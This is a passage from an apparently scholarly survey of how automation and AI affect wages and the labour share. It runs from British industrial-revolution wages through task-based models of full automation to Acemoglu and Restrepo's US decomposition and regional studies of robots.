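| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% |

In Crafts's account, profits grew mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent. If there was a pause in the labour share, it came in the late eighteenth century and was shorter and shallower. This makes Britain a poor example of technology shifting income from labour to capital. Even so, workers' living standards improved little, since the consumption wage was only 14 per cent higher in 1830 than in 1770.

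Even that figure is disputed. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was no pause in wage growth. Allen, in *Pessimism preserved*, combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's price index and an older one by Charles Feinstein, and found wage growth close to Feinstein's low estimate. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer Clark's wage data.

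Economists who accept that wages grew slowly disagree about the cause. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the slow growth to rapid population growth. Crafts calculates that under pre-industrial conditions, the extra population of 1820 would have lowered wages by about 25 per cent, so a small rise was a good result. *The Economist* blames expensive food, caused by war and grain tariffs. Allen thinks such events were probably incidental because his model fits without them, but that does not rule out an effect from food prices. Population growth is also hard to separate from his explanation, because it spreads the same capital over more people.

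The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and unemployment was generally modest. Poor workers without savings could not respond to low pay by working less, so most of the adjustment came through wages. The clearest case is the hand-loom weavers.

Machines first helped hand-loom weavers, because cheap machine-spun yarn increased demand for weaving. But Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the weavers' average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while their number rose from 184,000 to 240,000. There were still about as many in the early 1830s. Crafts puts the number at 43,000 in 1850, so most of the jobs disappeared decades after pay fell.

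The power loom explains only part of the collapse. Piece rates had been falling since about 1800, yet in 1813 the country still had only 2,400 power looms, compared with 212,000 hand-loom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, and the boom had attracted many newcomers. But power looms then spread quickly, reaching at least 100,000 by 1833, and made a recovery impossible.

Acemoglu and Johnson think most weavers stayed because they had few alternatives. In 1820 factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and no other industry was booming. New kinds of work started to appear with the railways in the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850, too late to help someone who was a weaver in 1806. Workers also had no legal right to bargain collectively, so they could not easily claim a larger share of the gains where productivity rose.

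The national delay is weaker evidence about how long wages would take to recover from rapid automation, because British technology as a whole changed slowly. Crafts estimates that steam power added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13 per cent of British workers.

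## What happens if machines can do every task

In the models so far, investment and better machines raise the wage because they make the tasks that still need people relatively scarce. If machines can do every task, this scarcity disappears.

The simplest version treats people and machines as interchangeable in all work:

Y = γM·K + γL·L

One more worker adds γL to output, so the wage equals γL. Neither the number of machines, K, nor their productivity, γM, affects it.

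Suppose an invention lets machines do every task in the example economy, up from 40%, while all productivities stay at 1. The economy has only one unit of capital, so firms give machines half the tasks and people the other half, at equal cost.

| | Output | Wage | Rental rate | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do 40% of tasks | 1.96 | 1.176 | 0.784 | 60% |
| Machines can do every task | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
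| The same, with ten times as many machines | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| The same, with machines ten times as productive | 11 | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The wage falls by 15 per cent and stays there, even when output more than quintuples. No firm pays a worker more than a machine would cost for the same task. That cost is always one unit of output here, because a machine that does ten times as much also rents for ten times as much.

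Caselli and Manning's theorem that automation must raise the average wage does not apply here, because it depends on the rental rate returning to its old level. With full automation, the rental rate equals γM no matter how much people invest, so owners of capital keep the whole gain.

Workers still benefit from anything that makes them more productive themselves. If γL doubles, so does the wage.

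### Growth without wage growth

Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura (2023), in *Automation and economic growth in a task-based neoclassical growth model*, derive the same equation from the task model with an elasticity of one. They let firms automate any task as soon as a machine is cheaper. Firms then hand tasks to machines until the two cost the same, which happens when:

I/(1−I) = γM·K/(γL·L)

Substituting this into the Cobb–Douglas output equation makes the equation linear. An extra machine raises the value of human work, but it also leads firms to automate more tasks, and the two effects on the wage cancel exactly.

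If machines can do every task and people save a fixed share of output, capital can grow forever without new technology. Suppose £100 of machines adds £40 to output each year, people save 30 per cent of output, and £10 of those machines wears out each year. In the long run, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, but the wage does not grow and the labour share falls towards zero.

In a second version, people are better at some tasks than at others. More capital then raises the wage, but only up to what people produce in the task they do best. The following figures assume that people are twice as productive in the last task as in the first:

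| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.51 | 57% |
| 10 | 11.9 | 1.81 | 15% |
| 100 | 102 | 1.97 | 2% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Ikeshita and colleagues also consider a limit beyond which firms cannot automate. In their model, the remaining tasks still need workers once the economy reaches this limit. More capital therefore raises the wage again, but each new machine adds less to output, and growth eventually stops.

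### A race between automation and investment

Wages can collapse well before machines can do every task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives when machines can do them all. New kinds of jobs don't protect workers from automation, because Korinek and Suh break work into very small tasks and treat a new job as a new combination of existing tasks. For example, writing prompts for a chatbot consists of deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging it.

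Wages reach their lowest level once the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K+L), where K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. This fraction is half in the example economy, which has one unit of each, and 91 per cent with ten times as much capital. In one illustration with that much capital and an elasticity of 0.2, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent before machines reach 91 per cent. Rising wages therefore do not show that a collapse is far away.

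Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios with an elasticity of 0.5:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Grow about as fast as output, at 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
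| Bout of automation | Many at once, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. The paper's parameters imply that wages fall by 64 per cent, from 1.40 at the start to a floor of 0.5. The periods of 5 and 20 years come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the model does not predict when any of this would happen.

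If human tasks never run out, the long-run result depends on how quickly firms automate them. With these parameters, faster automation means faster wage growth as long as firms automate less than 9 per cent of the remaining tasks a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but more slowly the faster firms automate. Above 18 per cent, investment cannot keep up and wages fall to the floor. (The paper gives a labour share of one for the middle range, which must be a slip, since wages there grow more slowly than output. The share tends to zero.)

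These limits assume that people end up saving 56 per cent of output. If they saved 30 per cent, the upper limit would be 5 per cent a year. If they saved 20 per cent, their savings would do little more than replace worn-out machines, and even slow automation would eventually push wages to the floor. The business-as-usual scenario is therefore less safe than it looks, especially given the doubts about how readily savers supply capital.

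Wages also do worse if production needs a resource in fixed supply. When 10 per cent of income goes to minerals, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years and fall to the return on capital after 25. Wages do much better if machines take over research too, because the resulting discoveries make both people and machines more productive, and the floor under wages rises.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

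Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what people earn when AI can do all work but computing power, or compute, is still limited. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for output to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. His examples include logistics, science, and producing food and energy. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps academic economics, can stay at a fixed amount without becoming extremely valuable or holding back growth.

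AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people because the compute is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) presents this as a prediction that most human work will not be automated, but Restrepo says only that much of today's work may never be.

For people whose most demanding work AI also does, the wage settles at:

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

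Here A is the amount of output that one more unit of compute produces. If the compute that replaces an accountant for an hour is worth £15, the accountant earns £15 an hour. Since A settles at a constant level, so does the wage. People in work that firms do not automate earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise firms would automate it, so this work can provide jobs but not rising wages.

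The labour share cannot exceed people's share of all compute, counting each worker as the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and a 2023 estimate of about 10^21 for all the world's computers. By these estimates, computers would need 80,000 to 8 million times as much capacity to match 8 billion people. If capacity doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years, after which the labour share would have to fall below one half. The share then tends to zero as compute keeps growing. The timing is very rough, since an AI system may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

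Restrepo also concludes that total wages cannot end up lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up their own economy without AI and produce what they used to, so competitive employers must pay them at least that much. But he compares this outcome with an economy that has no compute at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in their reply, *Discussion*, that workers may still lose in moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

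The example economy supports them. The wage is 1 both with no machines and with full automation, so Restrepo's guarantee holds. But existing machines have already raised the wage to 1.176 by making workers' remaining tasks more valuable, and full automation removes that gain. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee can fail if production needs other scarce resources, since workers who left the AI economy would have to compete with it for those resources.

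His result that wages stay flat also depends on no other technological progress taking place. When he lets AI do science, a common level of knowledge multiplies the output of both people and compute. His equations then imply that wages grow as fast as knowledge, although the labour share still falls to zero.

The path to this outcome depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and the only limit is what AI is able to do, each breakthrough can displace people suddenly. Workers whose skills AI cannot yet replace may earn very high wages for a while, then lose that premium when AI becomes able to do the last of their tasks.

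### A few human tasks can be enough

The outcome is very different if even a small part of the work always needs people. With an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited machines, the wage in the example economy would be 1/(1−m)², where m is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The wage would be 100 if machines could do 90 per cent of tasks and 10,000 if they could do 99 per cent, but only 1 if they could do every task.

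Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the remaining human tasks "weak links", because output depends on the scarcest task. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at a set of tasks that now receives a share s of income, while the inputs to all other tasks stayed the same, output would be multiplied by:

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

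If these tasks are half of all paid work, or about a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. It would rise by half at an elasticity of 0.5 and become infinite at an elasticity of one.

In the long run, their results depend on how many tasks stay with people:

| Tasks that machines never take over | Capital share | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed 3% | Falls to zero | Slows to about 0.5% a year |
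| None | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| A fraction that shrinks towards zero | Settles near 36% | Depends on how fast machines improve |

In the first case, machines become so productive that their services are almost free, and all income goes to labour. Growth then depends on how fast people improve at the tasks they keep.

If machines keep improving as they have across American business, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and the three cases look the same for about 75 years, so economists could not tell from statistics in time which one applies. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the calculation shows how long a few slow tasks can delay rapid growth.

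In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and the AI industry's ambitious ones to this view of weak links. The historical measurements behind the view are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge when firms had automated them. If automation had been half as fast as the tool estimated, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

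### Which tasks might stay with people

The equations give the wage for a given set of human tasks, but whether any such tasks will remain depends on future technology, tastes and law. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably keep some work for at least several decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Restrepo assumes instead that AI will eventually control machines well enough to do physical work too, and neither view is based on measurement.

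For work done on a computer, much depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8 per cent a year in 2008–2013, although the kinds of chip used for AI kept improving for longer. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, whereas more efficient hardware helped only as much as a 45-fold increase. Thompson and colleagues expect both kinds of progress to reach limits eventually but do not say when.

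Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people must still decide which hypothesis to test in research. This describes how people and computers divide the work, but it does not show that AI could never make such choices.

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than paying people to do it. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades in some tasks that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Halving every year cuts a cost about a thousandfold in ten years, so automating these tasks must now cost far more than the wages it would save.

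Customers may also want a person to do the work. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose effort and struggle are part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo doubts that many people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist knew them perfectly and never tired. Even a lasting preference for people raises wages indefinitely only if customers keep spending more on human service as they get richer. If they eventually have enough of it, it becomes supplementary work and its pay levels off.

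Finally, the law could reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh mention judges, lawmakers and priests, but note that society may find it hard to keep human judges if machines prove much fairer. They also calculate that, in their 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest long-run wage growth would impose a broad limit on automation starting in year 14. Wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing, but output would eventually be only a tiny fraction of what full automation could have produced.

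## Measuring the balance for a whole economy

Nobody can count every task that people lose and gain across an economy, so Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated the displacement and reinstatement effects in the United States since 1947 from official statistics. These statistics show how much each industry produces, what it pays in wages, and what labour and capital cost. In 2022 they published a second estimate, which compares groups of workers instead of industries.

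### Splitting up the wage bill

The wage bill, W·L, is the total that private employers pay for labour. It rises with both pay and employment, so it measures demand for labour without showing how a change divides between the two. Each industry pays its labour share out of its own part of GDP, so:

wage bill = GDP × sum over industries of (share of GDP × labour share)

Growth in the wage bill per inhabitant then has four parts:

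- The productivity effect is growth in GDP per person.
- The composition effect comes from activity moving between industries with high and low labour shares.
- The substitution effect is the change in labour shares within industries that follows from a change in the relative price of labour and capital.
- The change in task content is whatever change in labour shares remains. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute it to automation and new tasks.

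Task content is the fraction of an industry's tasks that people do, adjusted for how productive people and machines are at them. When the elasticity of substitution is one, task content equals N−I.

The substitution effect in each industry is:

(1−ε) × (1−s_L) × (wage growth − growth of the rental rate − g)

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution, s_L is the labour share, and g is how much faster labour's productivity grows than capital's. Economists cannot observe g directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo start by assuming that all progress makes labour more productive, and set g equal to growth in output per worker, which was 2 per cent a year before 1987 and 1.46 per cent afterwards. For ε they use 0.8, an estimate for whole industries by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. Estimates for single firms are lower, between 0.4 and 0.7, because they leave out customers who switch between firms.

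### An invented furniture industry

Suppose that over ten years the labour share in furniture-making falls from 60 to 55 per cent. Wages rise by 25 per cent, the rental rate rises by 5 per cent, and g adds up to 15 per cent. All changes are in logarithms, so they can be added.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in labour share | ln(55/60) | −8.7% |
| Change in the relative price of labour | 25 − 5 − 15 | +5% |
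| Substitution effect | 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 | +0.4% |
| Change in task content | −8.7 − 0.4 | −9.1% |

Labour became slightly more expensive relative to capital, even after adjusting for its higher productivity. With an elasticity below one, this should have raised the labour share a little. The share fell instead, which under this method implies a loss of tasks that lowered the industry's wage bill by 9.1 per cent. If value added grew by 20 per cent, the wage bill grew by 20 + 0.4 − 9.1 = 11.3 per cent.

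To separate displacement from reinstatement, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that over any five years an industry either automates or adds new tasks, but not both. They count a negative five-year average as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement, then weight each industry by its share of national wages. If furniture pays a tenth of all wages, its average of about −0.9 percent a year adds about 0.09 percentage points a year to national displacement.

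The composition effect depends on where activity goes. If production worth 2 per cent of GDP moves from furniture, where workers now receive 55 per cent of value added, to services where they receive 65 per cent, wages rise by 0.2 per cent of GDP. This effect was large in the nineteenth century. Between about 1850 and 1870, as American farms mechanised, the wage share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent. But activity was moving to industry, where the wage share was 47 per cent in 1850 and 55 per cent by 1890. The recent move from manufacturing to services has added much less, because the two sectors have similar labour shares.

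### American labour demand from 1947 to 2017

The data cover 43 industries in the earlier period and 61 in the later one. The table gives average annual contributions to growth in the wage bill per person.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Composition and substitution (remainder) | about +0.1% | about +0.1% |
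| Growth in the wage bill per person | +2.5% | +1.33% |

Before 1987, displacement and reinstatement cancelled out, and the wage bill grew about as fast as the economy. Afterwards, displacement became stronger and reinstatement weaker. Over the next thirty years, the net loss of tasks reduced demand for labour by 10 per cent. Most of that reduction came late in the period, and the wage bill per person hardly grew after 2000.

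Annual growth in the wage bill fell by 1.17 percentage points. Slower productivity growth explains more of this slowdown than the shift in tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise. The productivity effect fell by 0.86 points, while faster displacement subtracted 0.22 points and weaker reinstatement 0.12.

The two causes may be connected. New tasks raise productivity, so creating fewer of them slows growth. Lower wages also reduce what a firm saves by replacing a worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that a strong focus on automation may lead inventors to pursue more marginal projects, and that many recent machines may be so-so technologies. They present these as ideas to examine, and the decomposition does not test them.

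Displacement was strongest in manufacturing, at 1.1 per cent a year after 1987, or about a third in total. Manufactured goods also became cheaper relative to other products, which reduced the sector's wage bill by a further 40 per cent. Inelastic demand, which is central to Bessen's account of textiles and steel, therefore reduced the wage bill about as much as the loss of tasks did.

### Where investment and better machines appear

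After machines had taken over five more tasks in the example economy, a 27 per cent increase in capital raised output by 11.5 per cent and left the labour share at 0.55. The decomposition would count the whole increase in output as a productivity effect, as it would if the existing machines had become 27 per cent more productive. Better-educated workers and a larger fraction of the population in work also raise GDP per person.

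When the elasticity is below one, investment also raises the labour share, and the method counts that rise as substitution. The method therefore spreads the effects of capital accumulation and deepening over two terms and doesn't give a separate figure for capital accumulation or for deepening.

The displacement of 0.70 per cent a year leaves out the savings from automation's lower costs, which are included in the 1.54 per cent growth in GDP per person. Automation would have left labour demand unchanged if it had caused 0.70 points of that growth, a little under half, but the decomposition does not show whether it did.

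The method can also misclassify deepening as new tasks. If machines improve faster than the assumed g implies, the true substitution effect is larger than the calculated one, and the method counts the difference as reinstatement. At a labour share of 60 per cent and an elasticity of 0.8, each percentage point of error in g changes the result by 0.08 percentage points a year.

In their robustness checks, Acemoglu and Restrepo varied g between 1 and 3 per cent before 1987 and between zero and 2 per cent afterwards. The results barely changed, but all these values imply that labour improves at least as fast as capital. Jones and Tonetti's preliminary estimate is that capital improves at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour. The two studies may not measure capital in the same units, but taken at face value, Jones and Tonetti's figure would lower the change in task content by about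 0.4 points a year in both periods.

The net loss of tasks after 1987 would then double. The years before 1987 would also show a net loss, and better machines would have done more than new tasks to keep the labour share stable. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept the direction of this correction, since they describe their g as an upper bound and say it leads them to understate displacement.

### How much depends on the elasticity

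The change in task content is a residual, so it includes any error in the substitution effect. For the furniture industry, the choice of elasticity has little effect on the residual because the relative price of labour moved by only 5 per cent. The residual is −9.7 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and −8.3 per cent at 1.2. If the relative price had moved by 30 per cent, the substitution effect would have been 2.4 per cent at an elasticity of 0.8 and 6 per cent at 0.5. Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated the decomposition with other elasticities and found very similar results.

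They also found that the older formulas, in which technology only makes labour or capital more productive, could explain the same labour shares with no change in tasks only if productivity had grown several times faster than the country had ever experienced. Under the formula, with an elasticity of 0.8 and a labour share of 60 per cent, labour's productivity must grow an extra 8.75 per cent every year to lower the labour share by 0.70 per cent a year.

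The argument is weaker at lower elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.5, the required growth is 3.5 per cent a year, which is still more than twice the actual growth of output per worker after 1987, so some change in tasks remains the more plausible explanation.

### Hidden flows and measurement errors

Suppose an industry automates tasks worth 6 per cent of its wage bill and adds new ones worth 5 per cent in the same five years. The method records only the net change, which is 1 per cent of displacement and no reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore treat their estimates of displacement and reinstatement as lower bounds. When they used yearly changes instead of five-year averages, both estimates were larger, and the contrast between the two periods remained.

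Measurement errors, by contrast, inflate the estimates of both displacement and reinstatement. If errors raise the recorded labour share by 0.5 per cent a year in half of all industries and lower it by as much in the other half, the method shows 0.25 per cent of displacement and 0.25 per cent of reinstatement even though no task has shifted between labour and capital. Averaging over five years reduces this problem but may not remove it. The evidence that task content was stable overall before 1987 is therefore stronger than the evidence that large displacement and reinstatement effects were cancelling each other out.

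### Other reasons for a falling labour share

A mark-up is the amount by which a firm's price exceeds its costs. If furniture makers raise their mark-up from 10 to 20 per cent, the labour share falls from 60 to 55 per cent, and the method gives the same estimate of lost tasks as in the earlier example. Official data count monopoly profits as capital income, which makes this hard to detect.

Unions don't cause such a problem as long as firms choose how many people to hire at the negotiated wage, but one would arise if employers gained more power to hold wages down. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that mark-ups and employer power could both cause errors, and leave them to later work.

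Restrepo has since replied to the mark-up objection. Most of the decline in the American labour share took place in manufacturing, where estimated mark-ups and the concentration of sales in large firms rose least. The 2022 study also found that industrial robots, dedicated machinery and specialised software explain about half of the decline across industries between 1987 and 2016. This result holds after controlling for mark-ups, concentration and falling union membership.

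Another objection is that the median firm's labour share has not fallen since the 1980s, although the national share has. In a model by Restrepo and Joachim Hubmer, automating each task has a fixed cost. Large firms can spread that cost over more output, so they automate first, and the national share falls while the median firm's share changes little. Automation is therefore compatible with the pattern, but successful firms with high profits and few workers could also produce it.

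Trade affects the decomposition in two ways. Imports of finished goods change prices and the mix of industries, so they should not affect task content, and Chinese imports show no relation to it. Offshoring, in which a firm buys parts or services abroad that its own workers used to provide, removes tasks from American workers, and industries that offshored more lost more task content. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that controlling for offshoring does not weaken the link between automation and task content, because offshoring and automation affected different industries. But the national total still includes offshoring, so part of the 0.70 per cent is work that moved to other countries.

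The treatment of self-employed income also matters, because it is partly pay and partly a return on capital. The main decomposition excludes it. Including it raises the labour share for American farms in 1900–1910 from 18 per cent to around 50 per cent, but in the modern data the results are similar with or without it.

### Checks against direct signs of automation

If the residual measures tasks, it should be lowest in the industries that automated most. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared it with three indicators of automation (robots, routine jobs and the use of advanced factory equipment) and four of new work, such as new job titles and tasks that workers describe as increasingly important. All seven are related to the residual in the expected direction. An industry with ten more robots per thousand workers lost about 14 per cent more of its task content between 1987 and 2017, or 11 per cent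 more after controlling for imports and offshoring.

Each indicator on its own explains only 8 to 18 per cent of the differences in the residual between industries. Two of the seven, the share of routine jobs and the growing variety of occupations, lose statistical significance in some versions with controls. The residual therefore partly reflects automation, but it also reflects many other things.

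The claim that the balance has worsened rests partly on the period before 1987, which these comparisons do not cover. The counts of job titles in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* do not settle whether it has worsened either. Restrepo himself wrote in 2023 that existing research did not yet provide a clear quantitative answer on whether automation had accelerated since the 1980s.

Patent data offer some further support. Restrepo cites work by Leonid Kogan and colleagues on American manufacturing from 1958 to 2018, which measures how closely the text of breakthrough patents matches the tasks in an occupation. Where many more such patents appeared, output per worker rose by 2.8 per cent over five years and the labour share fell by 1.25 per cent. Average pay, which is output per worker times the labour share, therefore still rose by about 1.5 per cent, though changes in the workforce could explain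 part of the rise.

### Comparing groups of workers

The decomposition treats all workers as one group. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by gender, age, education, race and birthplace in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022). For each group, they estimated the fraction of its 1980 tasks that machines had taken over by 2016. They did this by averaging the group's task losses across industries, weighted by the share of the group that worked in each. If half of a group worked in car plants and lost 20 per cent of its tasks there, and the other half worked in hospitals and lost 2 per cent, the group lost 11 per cent.

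If a group lost 10 per cent more of its tasks, its wages fell by 15 per cent relative to other groups and its employment rate fell by 4.4 percentage points. The link holds after controlling for education and changes in the industries where people worked. Task losses account for about half of the changes in relative wages between groups over the period.

More machines of the existing kind, or better ones, cannot easily explain this pattern, because in the simplest case of Restrepo's model they raise every group's wage by the same percentage. For the same reason, comparing groups cannot measure how much accumulation and deepening raised everyone's wages.

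Comparing wage changes between groups cannot measure automation's effect on the average wage. If every group gained 10 per cent from cheaper goods, the gaps between groups would look the same as if nobody had gained. Calculating the average effect requires a general-equilibrium model, in which wages, prices and the division of tasks adjust across the whole economy. The model combines each group's task losses with the cost savings on each automated task and the propagation matrix, which accounts for spillovers between groups.

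By this estimate, automation has raised the general level of wages by about 6 per cent since 1980, or less than 0.2 per cent a year. Each additional 1 per cent of tasks lost lowers a group's relative wage by 1.5 per cent, so groups whose task losses exceeded the average by more than about 4 percentage points earned less in real terms than they would have without automation.

The 6 per cent rise in wages is much less certain than the differences between groups, because it depends on the supply of capital. In the model, firms can obtain capital at a constant cost, so the whole productivity gain must go to wages. With a labour share of 0.6, the rise corresponds to a productivity gain of 3.6 per cent. Moll and colleagues let the return on capital rise and found that automation lowered the average wage by 1 per cent in the long run. Automation also reduces costs by less in their model, so the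 supply of capital explains only part of the gap between the two results.

Lost rents could also shrink the gain. The productivity gain left after lost rents in Acemoglu and Restrepo's later study would raise the average wage by only 0.5 to 2 per cent at a labour share of 0.6.

### Other countries and recent estimates

Evidence from outside the United States is less complete. Restrepo cites a study by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, who classified patents as automation if they describe ways to replace workers in some tasks. When the share of such patents in an industry rises by 1 percentage point, its labour share falls by 1.3 points. In most countries the share of automation patents rose by 10 points between 1980 and 2015. Applied to whole economies, the estimate would imply that the labour share fell by 13 points, more than it did even in the United States. Comparisons between industries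 are therefore a poor guide to national totals.

*Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review, reports several studies in which new demand for labour was mainly for skilled and non-production workers. In the American decomposition, industries with large changes in task content, in either direction, also came to employ a larger share of college graduates. Reinstatement can thus restore the national wage bill without restoring the earnings of the workers who lost tasks.

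In more recent figures, the size of the fall in the labour share depends heavily on the choice of data. *Resolving the automation paradox* cites official American statistics in which the labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, or by almost 0.5 per cent a year. The growth rates in the 2019 decomposition imply a fall of only 0.2 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017. This fall is probably smaller partly because the decomposition excludes self-employment income. Research that Acemoglu and Restrepo cite suggests that a measure including this income would have fallen further.

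For its own estimates, *Resolving the automation paradox* uses a third labour share series, which fell by 0.1 per cent a year between 1954 and 2019. It attributes 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages to this decline, and the rest to general productivity and more capital per hour of work. It finds that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises the wage by 2.4 per cent.

The 2.4 per cent gain appears to depend on the units of measurement. In the paper's formula, the wage gain from a 1 per cent fall in the labour share is roughly s_L × ln k − 1 per cent, where k is capital per hour of work. A gain of 2.4 per cent corresponds to about $200 of capital per hour. If k is measured in thousands of dollars, it is 0.2, its logarithm is negative, and the formula gives a wage loss of 2 per cent. In the task model, the corresponding term compares the cost of doing a task by hand with the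 cost of doing it by machine, and this comparison is the same in any units. The 16 per cent estimate is therefore poor evidence that a falling labour share has raised wages.

The paper's data on other countries do not depend on this formula. In eleven other industrialised economies, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, the labour share rose by an average of 0.06 per cent a year between 1995 and 2021. Firms in those countries also installed robots and software, so a country can automate without its labour share falling. Much of the American decline since 1987 may therefore be due to conditions specific to the United States.

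## What robots and other machines did to jobs in regions and firms

The decomposition of the American economy uses labour shares to infer how many tasks moved between people and machines. Studies of robots instead start with a machine that clearly takes over tasks, and track jobs and pay in the places and firms that use it. This makes the cause easier to identify, but the results only show how those places and firms fared relative to others. Estimating the effect on the whole economy takes further assumptions.

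Most of these studies use robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics, which defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine with several uses. The definition covers welding arms but not looms or lifts, which have only one purpose or need an operator.

### Robots in American commuting zones

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody records how many robots each zone has, so they estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its industries. If a tenth of a zone's workers make cars, and car makers nationwide install 50 robots per thousand workers, the zone's exposure from cars alone is 5 robots per thousand workers.

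An American industry might buy robots because it is already struggling, and its job losses would then have another cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured exposure using robot adoption in the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics. That adoption should reflect advances in robotics rather than conditions in American factories.

Over this period the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. An increase of that size lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its hourly wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with a zone without exposure. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs lost per robot. Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Many of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, which had fewer customers once local incomes fell.

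Zones that later received many robots had followed a similar path to other zones between 1970 and 1990, so the robots did not simply arrive in places already in decline. The car industry is a bigger concern because its share of local employment explains 67 per cent of the variation in exposure to robots, so anything else that hurt American car towns could look like an effect of robots. When Acemoglu and Restrepo separated robots in the car industry from those in other industries, the latter had effects of about the same size, though the estimates were less certain.

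Extending the period to 2014 makes the estimated effect on employment about 40 per cent smaller and the estimated effect on wages about 40 per cent larger. A possible explanation is that wages were still adjusting, which may have brought back some of the jobs.

The paper also tests whether other kinds of capital have the same effect. Zones whose industries accumulated more capital of all kinds had faster wage growth in all four versions of the test that Acemoglu and Restrepo report. Employment grew faster too, but the link is clear in only one of the four. This roughly matches the task model, which predicts that capital accumulation raises pay more reliably than employment. The evidence is weaker than the evidence on robots, because industries also invest more when demand for their products is growing.

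### What comparisons between places leave out

A regional study fits an equation of this kind:

change in employment = α + β × exposure to robots + other influences

The slope, β, is the effect of one more robot per thousand workers on a zone relative to other zones. The intercept, α, includes all the changes common to every zone. Robots may have caused some of those changes, but the data cannot separate their effect from that of interest rates, recessions or other national events. Economists call this the missing-intercept problem.

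Suppose half the country is exposed to robots and half is not. Three very different histories produce the same regional estimate:

| | Exposed zones | Other zones | Difference | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit elsewhere | −2% | 0% | −2% | −1% |
| Moderate benefit everywhere | −1% | +1% | −2% | 0% |
| Large benefit everywhere | +1% | +3% | −2% | +2% |

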